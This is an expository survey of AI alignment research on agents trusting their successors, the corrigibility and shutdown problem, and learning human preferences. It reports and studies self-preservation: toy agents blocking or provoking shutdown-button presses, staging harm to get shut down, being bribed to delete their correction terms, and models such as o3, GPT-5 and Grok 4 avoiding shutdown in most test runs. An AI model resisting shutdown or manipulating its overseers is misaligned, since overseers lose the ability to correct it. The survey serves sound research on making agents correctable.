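
In *understanding trust project update* (January 2026), Demski describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work. In the second, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens step 3. If the agent may misjudge the value of its later choice by up to $\varepsilon$, it never prefers a self-modification by more than $\varepsilon$. The paper then shows that the average error tends to zero for an agent that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the rewards. This result requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices affect each other or a commitment to keep trying every combination of ordinary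 actions, though less and less often.

An average that tends to zero still permits serious mistakes if they become rare enough. The exploration method also does not work for an agent that makes only one decision, and replacing itself with a more capable system may be such a decision.

James Payor returned to proofs in *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025). A program is asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor, and every program in the chain must accept the chocolate. If it accepts only successors that it can prove will keep the chain going, it runs into Löb's theorem when it considers a copy of itself. Payor changes the definition of a good program:

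$$\text{Good}(X)\leftrightarrow X\text{ takes chocolate}\ \wedge\ \forall Y\big(X\text{ accepts }Y\to\Box\,\text{Good}(Y)\big)$$

Payor's program always takes chocolate and accepts $Y$ exactly when it finds a proof of $\text{Good}(Y)$. The second half of the definition then requires only that if there is a proof of $\text{Good}(Y)$, there is a proof of $\text{Good}(Y)$. The program can prove this, so it accepts a copy of itself.

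An outside observer who trusts the proofs can conclude that every program in the chain will take the chocolate, but the program itself cannot. It also rejects a successor that accepts a mere proof that a proof exists. Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone else had proposed the idea 13 years earlier. He thinks that anything achievable here with probabilities should also be achievable in logic.

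In a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training program MATS, his 2026 project uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, to study when one should trust the other.

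### Is ordinary confidence enough?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, doubted that AI systems needed any of this. He argued in an online exchange with Fallenstein that people predict their own behavior reasonably well without solving the problem posed by Löb's theorem, and that software engineers prove useful facts about programs every day, although no method works for all programs. In his view, an AI system could restrict itself to changes that were easy to verify and demand a proof of safety with each one.

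Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started by demanding a proof with each change. The designers of the first system could not understand the design of the millionth system, so they would rely on the argument that the first system builds only safe successors. The first system could not understand that design either, so it would need the same argument, which Löb's theorem blocks.

Fallenstein agreed that the theorem does not apply to ordinary human reasoning, but did not think such reasoning reliable enough. If a computer emulation of Steinhardt tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself, Fallenstein expected it either to end up with different values or to stop for lack of confidence. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to get enough confidence.

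If each of a billion changes had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the emulation's values, about a thousand would corrupt them. For a 99% chance that none did, the risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred billion. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that nobody can detect and reverse a bad change. A proof about code also depends on assumptions about the hardware and the outside world, and the chance that those are wrong is unlikely to be as low as one in a hundred billion. Steinhardt wanted a concrete system that ran into the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer toy models but not a realistic AI system, since nobody could yet write one down.

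A commenter on Demski's post suggested avoiding much of the problem by keeping the learning algorithm fixed while the system it trains becomes more capable. Demski doubted that this would be enough, because training with an algorithm that nobody fully understands might produce an agent inside the system with its own views about self-improvement.

### Valid theorems and informal verdicts

*Understanding Trust* states the probabilistic problem formally for particular decision theories and sets of modifications, and anyone can check its proofs. But the problem's success criterion is weaker than the Löbian obstacle's. In the proof-based setting, one can at least identify the line of the argument that a solution has to replace. In the probabilistic setting, an outsider can easily prove tiling by assuming enough, as the first two theorems show, but then has to persuade others that the assumptions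 are reasonable. The Vingean principle helps, but Demski and colleagues could say only that their third theorem "almost" violates it.

The probabilistic version models the real problem more faithfully in one respect, because its agents weigh uncertain outcomes and can act without a proof. But it requires an agent to know how good its later choices will be before it has worked them out, and nobody has shown how to build an agent that reliably knows this when it makes a single irreversible change.

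## Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

An agent that trusts its successors will pass on whatever goals it has, and its designers may have got those goals wrong. If so, they would want to correct the agent or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why a capable agent might resist. An agent that maximizes a utility function $U$ can usually get more of what $U$ rewards if it keeps running with the same goal, so it has a reason to stop its designers from changing the goal, even if it knows they made a mistake in writing it. A *corrigible* agent cooperates with their corrections instead.

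In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein left corrigibility vague, but they were much more precise about utility indifference, the problem of switching an agent's preferences on demand. In the simplest case, the shutdown problem, the agent pursues its normal goal until someone presses a button, and from then on its goal is to shut down.

Soares and colleagues require much more of a corrigible agent than obeying a shutdown button. It must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or report them, and it must keep any systems it builds correctable. The phrase "at least" leaves this list open to further requirements. Soares and colleagues also reject simply adding a penalty for deception to the utility function, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread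 by installing a refrigerating element. They argue that the agent would search for deceptions that the penalty's definition had missed.

### A button and two utility functions

The model in *Corrigibility* has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function $U_N$, which may be wrong, and a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single $U$ that meets five criteria:

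- the agent shuts down if someone presses the button;
- it has no incentive to prevent the press;
- it has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it;
- it builds other agents, including successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise, it maximizes $U_N$.

The obvious combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can interfere, which lowers the value of normal operation to 9 but changes the chance of a press to 10% or 90%, whichever it prefers. Its choice depends on how much $U_S$ awards for shutting down:

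| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | **8.1** (chosen) | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** (chosen) | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** (chosen) |

In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. The less the agent loses by interfering, the narrower this range becomes, until only a value of exactly 10 works. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will always block the button if the value is low enough and try to get it pressed if the value is high enough. An agent that seeks shutdown is also dangerous, because it might do something harmful to frighten its programmers into pressing the button.

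A fixed utility for shutdown may make an agent indifferent to the shutdown button at first, but the agent's incentives shift when its prospects change. If it wins the lottery, it expects more from normal operation and so has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. A setback gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates how delicate the balance is between an agent's incentives to delay and to hasten a button press. The agent runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 for each one after that. Each electric car earns 1 both before and after the press. At any step, the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, it lobbies for delay. Holtman then varied the reward for electric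 cars after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, at 2.0 it stopped lobbying, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

### How utility indifference corrects the payoffs

A better idea is to have the agent keep the two sides balanced itself. This idea, utility indifference, comes from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a co-author of *Corrigibility*. The LessWrong article *utility indifference* credits an earlier report of his with inventing "the crisp problem" but not with solving it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction if someone presses the button. The correction depends on its first action $a$:

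$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a]$$

The first term compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down, and the second cancels what it expects to gain. In the example above, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it, and interfering is worth 9, so the agent leaves the button alone whatever value $U_S$ gives to shutting down. Once the button is pressed, the correction is fixed and cannot affect the agent's next choice, so the agent maximizes $U_S$ and shuts down.

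Until then, the agent behaves exactly as a $U_N$-maximizer would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. This causes two failures.

One problem is that the agent won't make the slightest sacrifice to ensure that other machines shut down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machinery respond to the shutdown button would lower $U_N$ from 10 to 9.99, while leaving it unresponsive would lower $U_S$ by 1,000 if someone pressed the button. The agent leaves the machinery unresponsive because the correction offsets the loss of 1,000, so only the loss of 0.01 affects its choice.

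The other failure is that the agent tries to "manage the news". Suppose $U_N$ awards 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 to the agent. But the agent can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after any bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

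Soares and colleagues suspect that counterfactual reasoning could fix the problem with the coin. If the agent calculated what it would get with the button disconnected, the arm would not change the odds of heads, and both options would be worth 5. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a goal-editing method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also uses counterfactual predictions, in this case of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. It produces a corrigible version of nearly any goal without reducing performance.

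Preserving the shutdown machinery is a harder problem because two of the criteria conflict. A true $U_N$-maximizer would not give up anything to keep its shutdown system working, but an agent has to give up something to build only machines that obey the button. Soares and colleagues ask how much it should give up but do not answer. There should be some limit, since an agent willing to give up any amount might spend vast resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. $U_S$ is also hard to write. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping every crane at once, but it would have to keep running for days to dismantle its work safely.

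Taylor and colleagues restated the problem in the 2016 agenda, under "averting instrumental incentives". They wanted to combine objective functions so that the system has no incentive to cause or prevent a change of objective, has an incentive to preserve its ability to change later, and has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect such changes. The last requirement rules out an agent that acts as though nobody will ever press the shutdown button. They knew of no solution that met all three requirements. They also hoped for a general method for removing other incentives, such as the incentive to acquire computing power, but they gave no test for such a method.

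### Extending indifference

In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to agents that learn from rewards. Suppose a robot earns more by fetching boxes from outside than by sorting them indoors, but people carry it inside whenever it rains. The robot may learn to avoid outdoor work because of the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns to do. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, already has this property under suitable conditions, because it estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available actions will follow, even if an interruption makes the robot do something else. A similar method, Sarsa, needs a small change to have the property. Safe interruptibility removes one incentive to avoid interruption, but *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible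 Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) points out that it does nothing to make the agent honest or its successors easy to shut down.

Holtman returned to the original list of five criteria. He argues that *Corrigibility* found no incentive to preserve shutdown behavior partly because its model places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. In his model the function is part of the world, so the agent or anyone else can rewrite it. The agent judges any rewrite by its current utility function, which includes the shutdown instructions, so it has a reason to protect those instructions as long as the shutdown button might be pressed. Holtman proves that his design meets all five, and a sixth he added, in a large class of "non-hostile" universes.

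Outside that class, the agent can be bribed to delete its correction term. In one simulation, a visiting cat offers an early version of the agent petrol cars to do this. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. A large penalty also makes extortion easier, because the agent will give up two cars to avert even an implausible threat to its reward function.

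Indifference also leaves the agent free to tamper with the button for unrelated reasons. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised car production by 1% for that step. The engineers therefore have to make sure that tampering always lowers the agent's utility.

### Deferring because the human knows better

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, at Berkeley, took a different approach in their off-switch game. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot does not know the action's value to the human, $u$, and being off is worth 0. If the human knows $u$ and allows only good actions, waiting is worth

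$$E[\max(u,0)]\ \ge\ \max(E[u],0)$$

so it is never worse than acting or switching off. For example, suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 2, switching off 0, and waiting 6. The robot wants to keep its off switch because the human's decision is informative.

This incentive can disappear if the robot is confident and the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5 in the example. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, the same error rate makes waiting worth only 8.9, while acting at once is worth 9.8. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues also recognized that a robot with another source of the same information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

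Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on an agent's uncertainty. In their example, an agent built to maximize people's internal satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and would learn this from people, but it would still resist when they tried to stop it from drugging them. Ryan Carey's 2018 reply to the off-switch game made a similar point with examples in which the programmers misspecify the possible reward functions and the robot no longer has a reason to obey. He wanted obedience to depend on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component.

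Later work found more exceptions. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2025 that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain of learning what people really prefer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports another group's finding that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several agents and finds that suitable beliefs about the game and the human's rationality can make the agents corrigible in particular cases.

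In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define "shutdown instructability", which places requirements on the human as well as the agent. The agent must obey, the human must shut it down whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and the shutdown itself must be harmless on average. They prove that these conditions protect the human from harm, but an obedient agent could still do a great deal of damage if the human is not vigilant.

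Nayebi, at Carnegie Mellon University, drops the reliance on uncertainty. He first proves that no single reward function can meet all five criteria in every environment where the agent can rewire its own rewards and some catastrophes earn positive reward by mistake. He then gives the agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task.

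In a single round of a version of the off-switch game, the agent scores +1 on deference if it waits and −1 if it does not. The weights make this difference larger than the most the agent could lose on truthfulness, side effects and the task combined, so it always waits. In a workshop version of the paper, Nayebi calls the work the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game".

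The proof for a single round works largely because the agent values deference most. It leaves open how to define deference and truthfulness so that a very capable agent cannot satisfy the definitions while misleading people. *Corrigibility* raised this problem as an objection to penalty terms. Nayebi partly answers it with a further theorem, which covers many rounds and agents that create copies of themselves. The theorem bounds the chance of a violation if the agent has learned each goal with only a small error. He regards learning the goals that accurately as an ordinary machine learning problem.

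### Thornley's theorem and preferences with gaps

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley shortened the list to three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the six assumptions behind Thornley's first theorem. They include that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on what other options are available, that it plans by working backwards from its later choices, and that it neither likes nor dislikes tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects with one, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. Thornley also proved that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate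 the button.

If an agent can always compare two outcomes, a small improvement to one of them can end its indifference to shutdown. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run in which it collects three coins and a long run in which it collects five. Adding a sixth coin to the long run makes the agent prefer that run, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

Thornley therefore proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, which does not rank runs of different lengths. Adding a sixth coin to one run then does not make the agent prefer it to a run of a different length. People often have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone who cannot choose between two careers usually still cannot choose when one of them pays ten dollars more.

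Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained small agents to collect coins in grid worlds. They rewarded the agents for choosing each run length equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible within the chosen length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents much less useful. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, a perfectly neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always gets 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. This method makes some loss unavoidable, because an agent that chose longer runs whenever they offered more would have a reason to avoid shutdown.

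Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows much about catastrophes. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running might change its mind when people urgently ask it to stop, either because the request is evidence of danger or because it cares about their wishes. This reply assumes that the agent already cares about roughly the right things, but programmers most need a shutdown button when it doesn't.

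### One problem or several

These researchers did not all work on the same problem.

| Work | Why the agent allows shutdown | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Holtman | Corrected rewards cancel the incentive to interfere | A non-hostile world; tampering has a cost |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The human's decision is informative | The human is reliable enough; the robot has not ruled out the true goal |
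| Thornley | It has no preference about how long it runs | Incomplete preferences, at some cost in performance |
| Nayebi | Deference outranks its task | Accurate definitions of deference and truthfulness |

Holtman set out to satisfy the 2015 list, while Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues asked when an agent that is learning a human's goal would choose to defer. Even researchers who start from *Corrigibility* disagree about what problem it posed. Nayebi takes the five criteria for the shutdown button as the definition of corrigibility. Thorstad takes the four broad requirements as the original shutdown problem, then replaces it with a narrower one about preventing existential catastrophe, in which the agent may encourage people to shut it down. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), by Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, goes further and proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down, which *Corrigibility*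 treats as a danger.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar asked in 2023 how likely a trained agent is to avoid shutdown in a situation unlike its training. They assumed that every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. For each reward function that favors shutting down, swapping two of its rewards gives another that makes a sufficiently patient agent keep running. When there are many ways to keep running, shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the reward functions are equally likely, because an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. Even if the assumption holds, the theorem only predicts how trained agents will behave and doesn't show how to design a corrigible one.

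The written criteria probably help explain why people from such varied backgrounds contributed. Holtman and Nayebi both reprint the list and prove which items their designs satisfy, and Thornley's shorter version stated the problem in terms familiar to philosophers. A newcomer could learn what to try from a ten-page paper that used little beyond expected utility.

But the list cannot explain the off-switch game, which does not use it, and researchers had other reasons to work on the topic. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose this problem to rally outside researchers because it seemed relatively easy to explain. There was also prize money. Thornley's paper grew out of an entry in a contest that covered corrigibility. A clear puzzle was also not enough by itself. MIRI held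 workshops on it with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody had "a really good idea".

### How well each problem was posed

The toy problem is mostly formal. The agent, the button and the two utility functions are defined exactly, and anyone can check the theorems about a proposed combination of those functions. But the requirement that the agent have no incentive to prevent a press is only partly formal. Soares and colleagues analyze actions that lower the chance of a press but also reduce $U_N$, and they acknowledge that some of these actions are innocent and that many manipulative actions fall outside this description. The success criterion is a list of desiderata that does not specify how much of $U_N$ an agent should give up to keep its successors obedient. Two researchers could therefore accept the same proof and disagree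 about whether it solves the problem.

People disagree about how well the toy problem represents the real one. In the discussion under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one commenter argued that assuming the agent maximizes expected utility makes the problem somewhere between hard to think about and unsolvable. Another replied that the theorems behind this assumption are still the best available for modeling rational agents. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the model to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope. They now regret emphasizing shutdown, because they were really interested in how an agent could let people keep adjusting its preferences.

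Tests of real systems have not settled the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose study Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behavior in three models by explaining exactly how to comply, which suggests that confusion about the task explains it better than a calculated goal of continuing to run. A member of the group that ran the original tests replied that confusion does not fully explain the behavior, since some models resisted more when the same instruction came from the developer instead of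 the user.

The broad problem of corrigibility still has no agreed formal statement, and the listed criteria are necessary but not sufficient. An agent that deceives its programmers or disables its off switch is clearly not corrigible. But Holtman has since described an agent that provably meets all the criteria, including his own, and is still less corrigible than people would want.

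## Value learning, ambiguity and mild optimization: problems with a formal core

A shutdown button limits the damage when designers have given an agent the wrong goal, but it doesn't help them find the right one. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein think it implausible that anyone could fully write out people's intentions, even for simple tasks, so an AI system would have to learn them. MIRI could borrow exact methods that machine learning researchers already had for inferring goals from behavior and for asking about unclear cases. MIRI also developed its own method for AI systems that stop at a good enough result.

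### Inferring what an operator wants

In the box on operator modeling, Soares and Fallenstein ask for a model that reveals the operator's preferences, can become arbitrarily accurate, and can represent the operator as part of the larger world. They consider inverse reinforcement learning a good start.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function $R$, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from the policy $\pi$ that someone follows and looks for the reward function. In the basic version the person makes no mistakes, so the answer is any $R$ for which

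$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}\,E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ \pi'\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Many reward functions always fit. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore calls the problem inherently ill-posed, which is true in Hadamard's sense because the solution is not unique.

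People also make mistakes, so an AI system has to infer their errors along with their preferences. Suppose a woman never buys chocolate but always eats it when there is some at home. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she errs | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| To eat less chocolate | She gives in when it is within reach | Keep it out of the house |
| To eat more chocolate | In the shop, she forgets how much she will want it | Buy her some |
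| To leave it on the shelf in shops and to eat it at home, each for its own sake | She never errs | Leave her alone |
| The opposite of everything she does | She always picks the worst option | Reverse all her choices |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine | Nothing helps or harms her |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair $(p,R)$, where $p$ is a planner and $R$ is a reward function. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality and biases. The pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. For any $\pi$ and any $R$, there is a planner that fits, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. The observer in the model already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so watching for longer cannot help.

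The usual way to choose among explanations that fit the data is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Take the simplest pair that fits. A program can apply its planner to its reward function to obtain $\pi$, and then needs only a few more lines to build any of the last three explanations in the table:

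- a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the lowest;
- a reward of zero everywhere, with the planner that always produces $\pi$.

All three are therefore almost as simple as an explanation can be. Negating a reward function and making the planner do the opposite also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

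Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. Part of their evidence is how detailed human biases are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

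Here, a formal statement exposed a missing assumption. MIRI already knew that people do not maximize a reward function. Taylor and colleagues wrote in the 2016 agenda that humans are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". Armstrong and Mindermann added that without assuming rationality, there is almost nothing to infer preferences from, even if one favors simple explanations. Someone has to supply what they call normative assumptions, about which preferences are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

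### What a model of behavior can and cannot recover

Most researchers supply the missing assumption by choosing a model of how people err. In a common one, Boltzmann rationality, a person takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, $\beta$ times the difference in value is about 1. Tea could be better by 1 with $\beta=1$, or by 10 with $\beta=0.1$, and if the model allowed $\beta=-1$, coffee would be better by 1.

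In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward function remains under three standard models. The ambiguity is harmless if an AI system uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it, but may not be in a new one. For example, someone who pulls a lever to get coffee might value the coffee or just like pulling the lever, and the difference matters only in a building where the same lever dispenses tea.

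They also prove that a slightly wrong discount factor $\gamma$ can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose someone gives up a reward of 10 now for a prize 20 steps later. The prize must be worth at least 12.2 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, but at least 27.9 if $\gamma$ is 0.95.

Watching people in several environments can help. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee transfer even if the reward function remains partly unknown. The proof assumes a correct model of behavior, so it does not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Choosing one reward function from those that fit also requires care, because *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that the most popular prior for this is biased.

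*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model of behavior with a limit on how far each person falls short of the best behavior. Suppose three routes have rewards that add up to 1, and a driver takes the first. If that choice is within 0.1 of the best, the third route is worth at most 0.55. If another driver takes the second route, and that choice is also within 0.1 of the best, the third route is worth at most 0.4. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough variety among the demonstrators, this method can recover the rewards that make ideal behavior optimal, even if nobody's behavior is close to ideal. The method beat existing ones in simple grid worlds and in fine-tuning language models. But the limits come from outside the data, and if one is too strict, the method can rule out the true reward.

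Operator modeling therefore becomes a formal problem with checkable solutions once someone has fixed a model of human error. The 2014 box did not specify that model, and behavior alone cannot show which model is right. The formal version also covers only half of the box, because it treats the operator as a policy and not as a physical part of the world. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs cover only inference from behavior, so a detailed model of the operator's brain might still reveal more about preferences than behavior does.

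### Knowing when to ask

An AI system that is unsure what people want could ask them, but first it has to detect its uncertainty. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein imagine training data that label happy people as good and suffering people as bad. A system might conclude that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and build animatronic dolls. In the box on ambiguity identification, they ask how to find the "dimensions which are neglected by the training data", in this case whether the figures are really human.

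The 2016 agenda illustrates the same problem with an old story about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. The network did remarkably well, but researchers then noticed that it had learned to recognize the weather, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, told Taylor and colleagues of a similar case in his laboratory, where a classifier identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

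Taylor and colleagues thought that "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh published in 2008, might help. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk by Jessica Taylor, presents it as a game. The learner has a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. For each new input, it can either give an answer or declare the input ambiguous and see the correct label. It loses if an answer is off by more than a small margin $\varepsilon$. It has to avoid losing without declaring too many inputs ambiguous.

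With two hypotheses about the tanks, the learner needs to ask only once:

| Picture | If tank type matters | If brightness matters | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tank, cloudy | American | American | Answers "American" |
| Soviet tank, sunny | Soviet | Soviet | Answers "Soviet" |
| American tank, sunny | American | Soviet | Asks, and learns that it is American |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | Soviet | Ruled out | Answers "Soviet" |

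The learner answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, so as long as the true one is among them, it never makes a mistake. Each question eliminates at least one false hypothesis, so with $N$ hypotheses it asks at most $N-1$ questions. (If the labels are partly random, one label may not be enough to eliminate a hypothesis, and the learner has to ask more.)

This guarantee holds whatever order the pictures come in, even if the Soviets start disguising their tanks once they know about the system. Many statistical methods would lose their guarantees if that happened, because they assume new cases resemble the training data. Conformal prediction, for example, gives a set of possible labels that includes the right one about 95% of the time, under a mild version of this assumption. Taylor and colleagues considered that insufficient when a single error could be disastrous.

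KWIK learning has two serious limits. Efficient algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. The guarantee also fails if none of the hypotheses is true. Suppose the user wants to know which army is using a tank, and the Americans have captured a Soviet tank and photographed it in sunshine. Both hypotheses give "Soviet", so the learner wrongly answers "Soviet" without asking the user.

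The 2016 agenda's open questions come from these limits. Taylor and colleagues asked what guarantees are possible for richer hypotheses, such as neural networks, and whether a learner can notice patterns that none of its hypotheses explains. One existing extension handles some such cases, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also asked whether a learner could represent ambiguity without comparing separate hypotheses.

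Taylor's own approach was to let the learner's prior $Q$ be wrong, but not too wrong. If $P$ is an unknown better prior, she required that for some number $k$ and every possible labeling $f$,

$$Q(f)\ge \tfrac1k P(f)$$

Adding this up over the labelings for which a plan ends in disaster gives $P(\text{disaster})\le k\,Q(\text{disaster})$. If $k$ is 100 and the learner accepts only plans whose chance of disaster under $Q$ is less than one in a million, their chance of disaster under $P$ is less than one in 10,000. Taylor reported early results suggesting that such a learner could do fairly well while avoiding catastrophes, at least in some settings.

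### Asking a mentor before a catastrophe

Later work has made the most progress on richer hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can copy a mentor's action whenever it asks. Theorists usually require only that the average loss per round tends to zero. As with self-modification, this is too weak when a mistake can be irreversible, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's.

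They first prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, a learner either asks constantly or almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. This is true even if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. But if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, their algorithm achieves the goal and asks less and less often. Such a class can be infinite, so this is progress beyond small sets of hypotheses. The algorithm still has to know a class that contains the mentor's policy, so the problem of having no true hypothesis remains.

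*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have permanent effects. Its guarantee is weaker, since the total shortfall may keep growing, though less than proportionally with time. In earlier experiments, reported in *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues trained simulated agents to recognize situations they could not undo, such as having pushed an object off a table. The agents learned to avoid these situations and to ask for help when they got into one, and they needed less human intervention than agents trained by existing methods.

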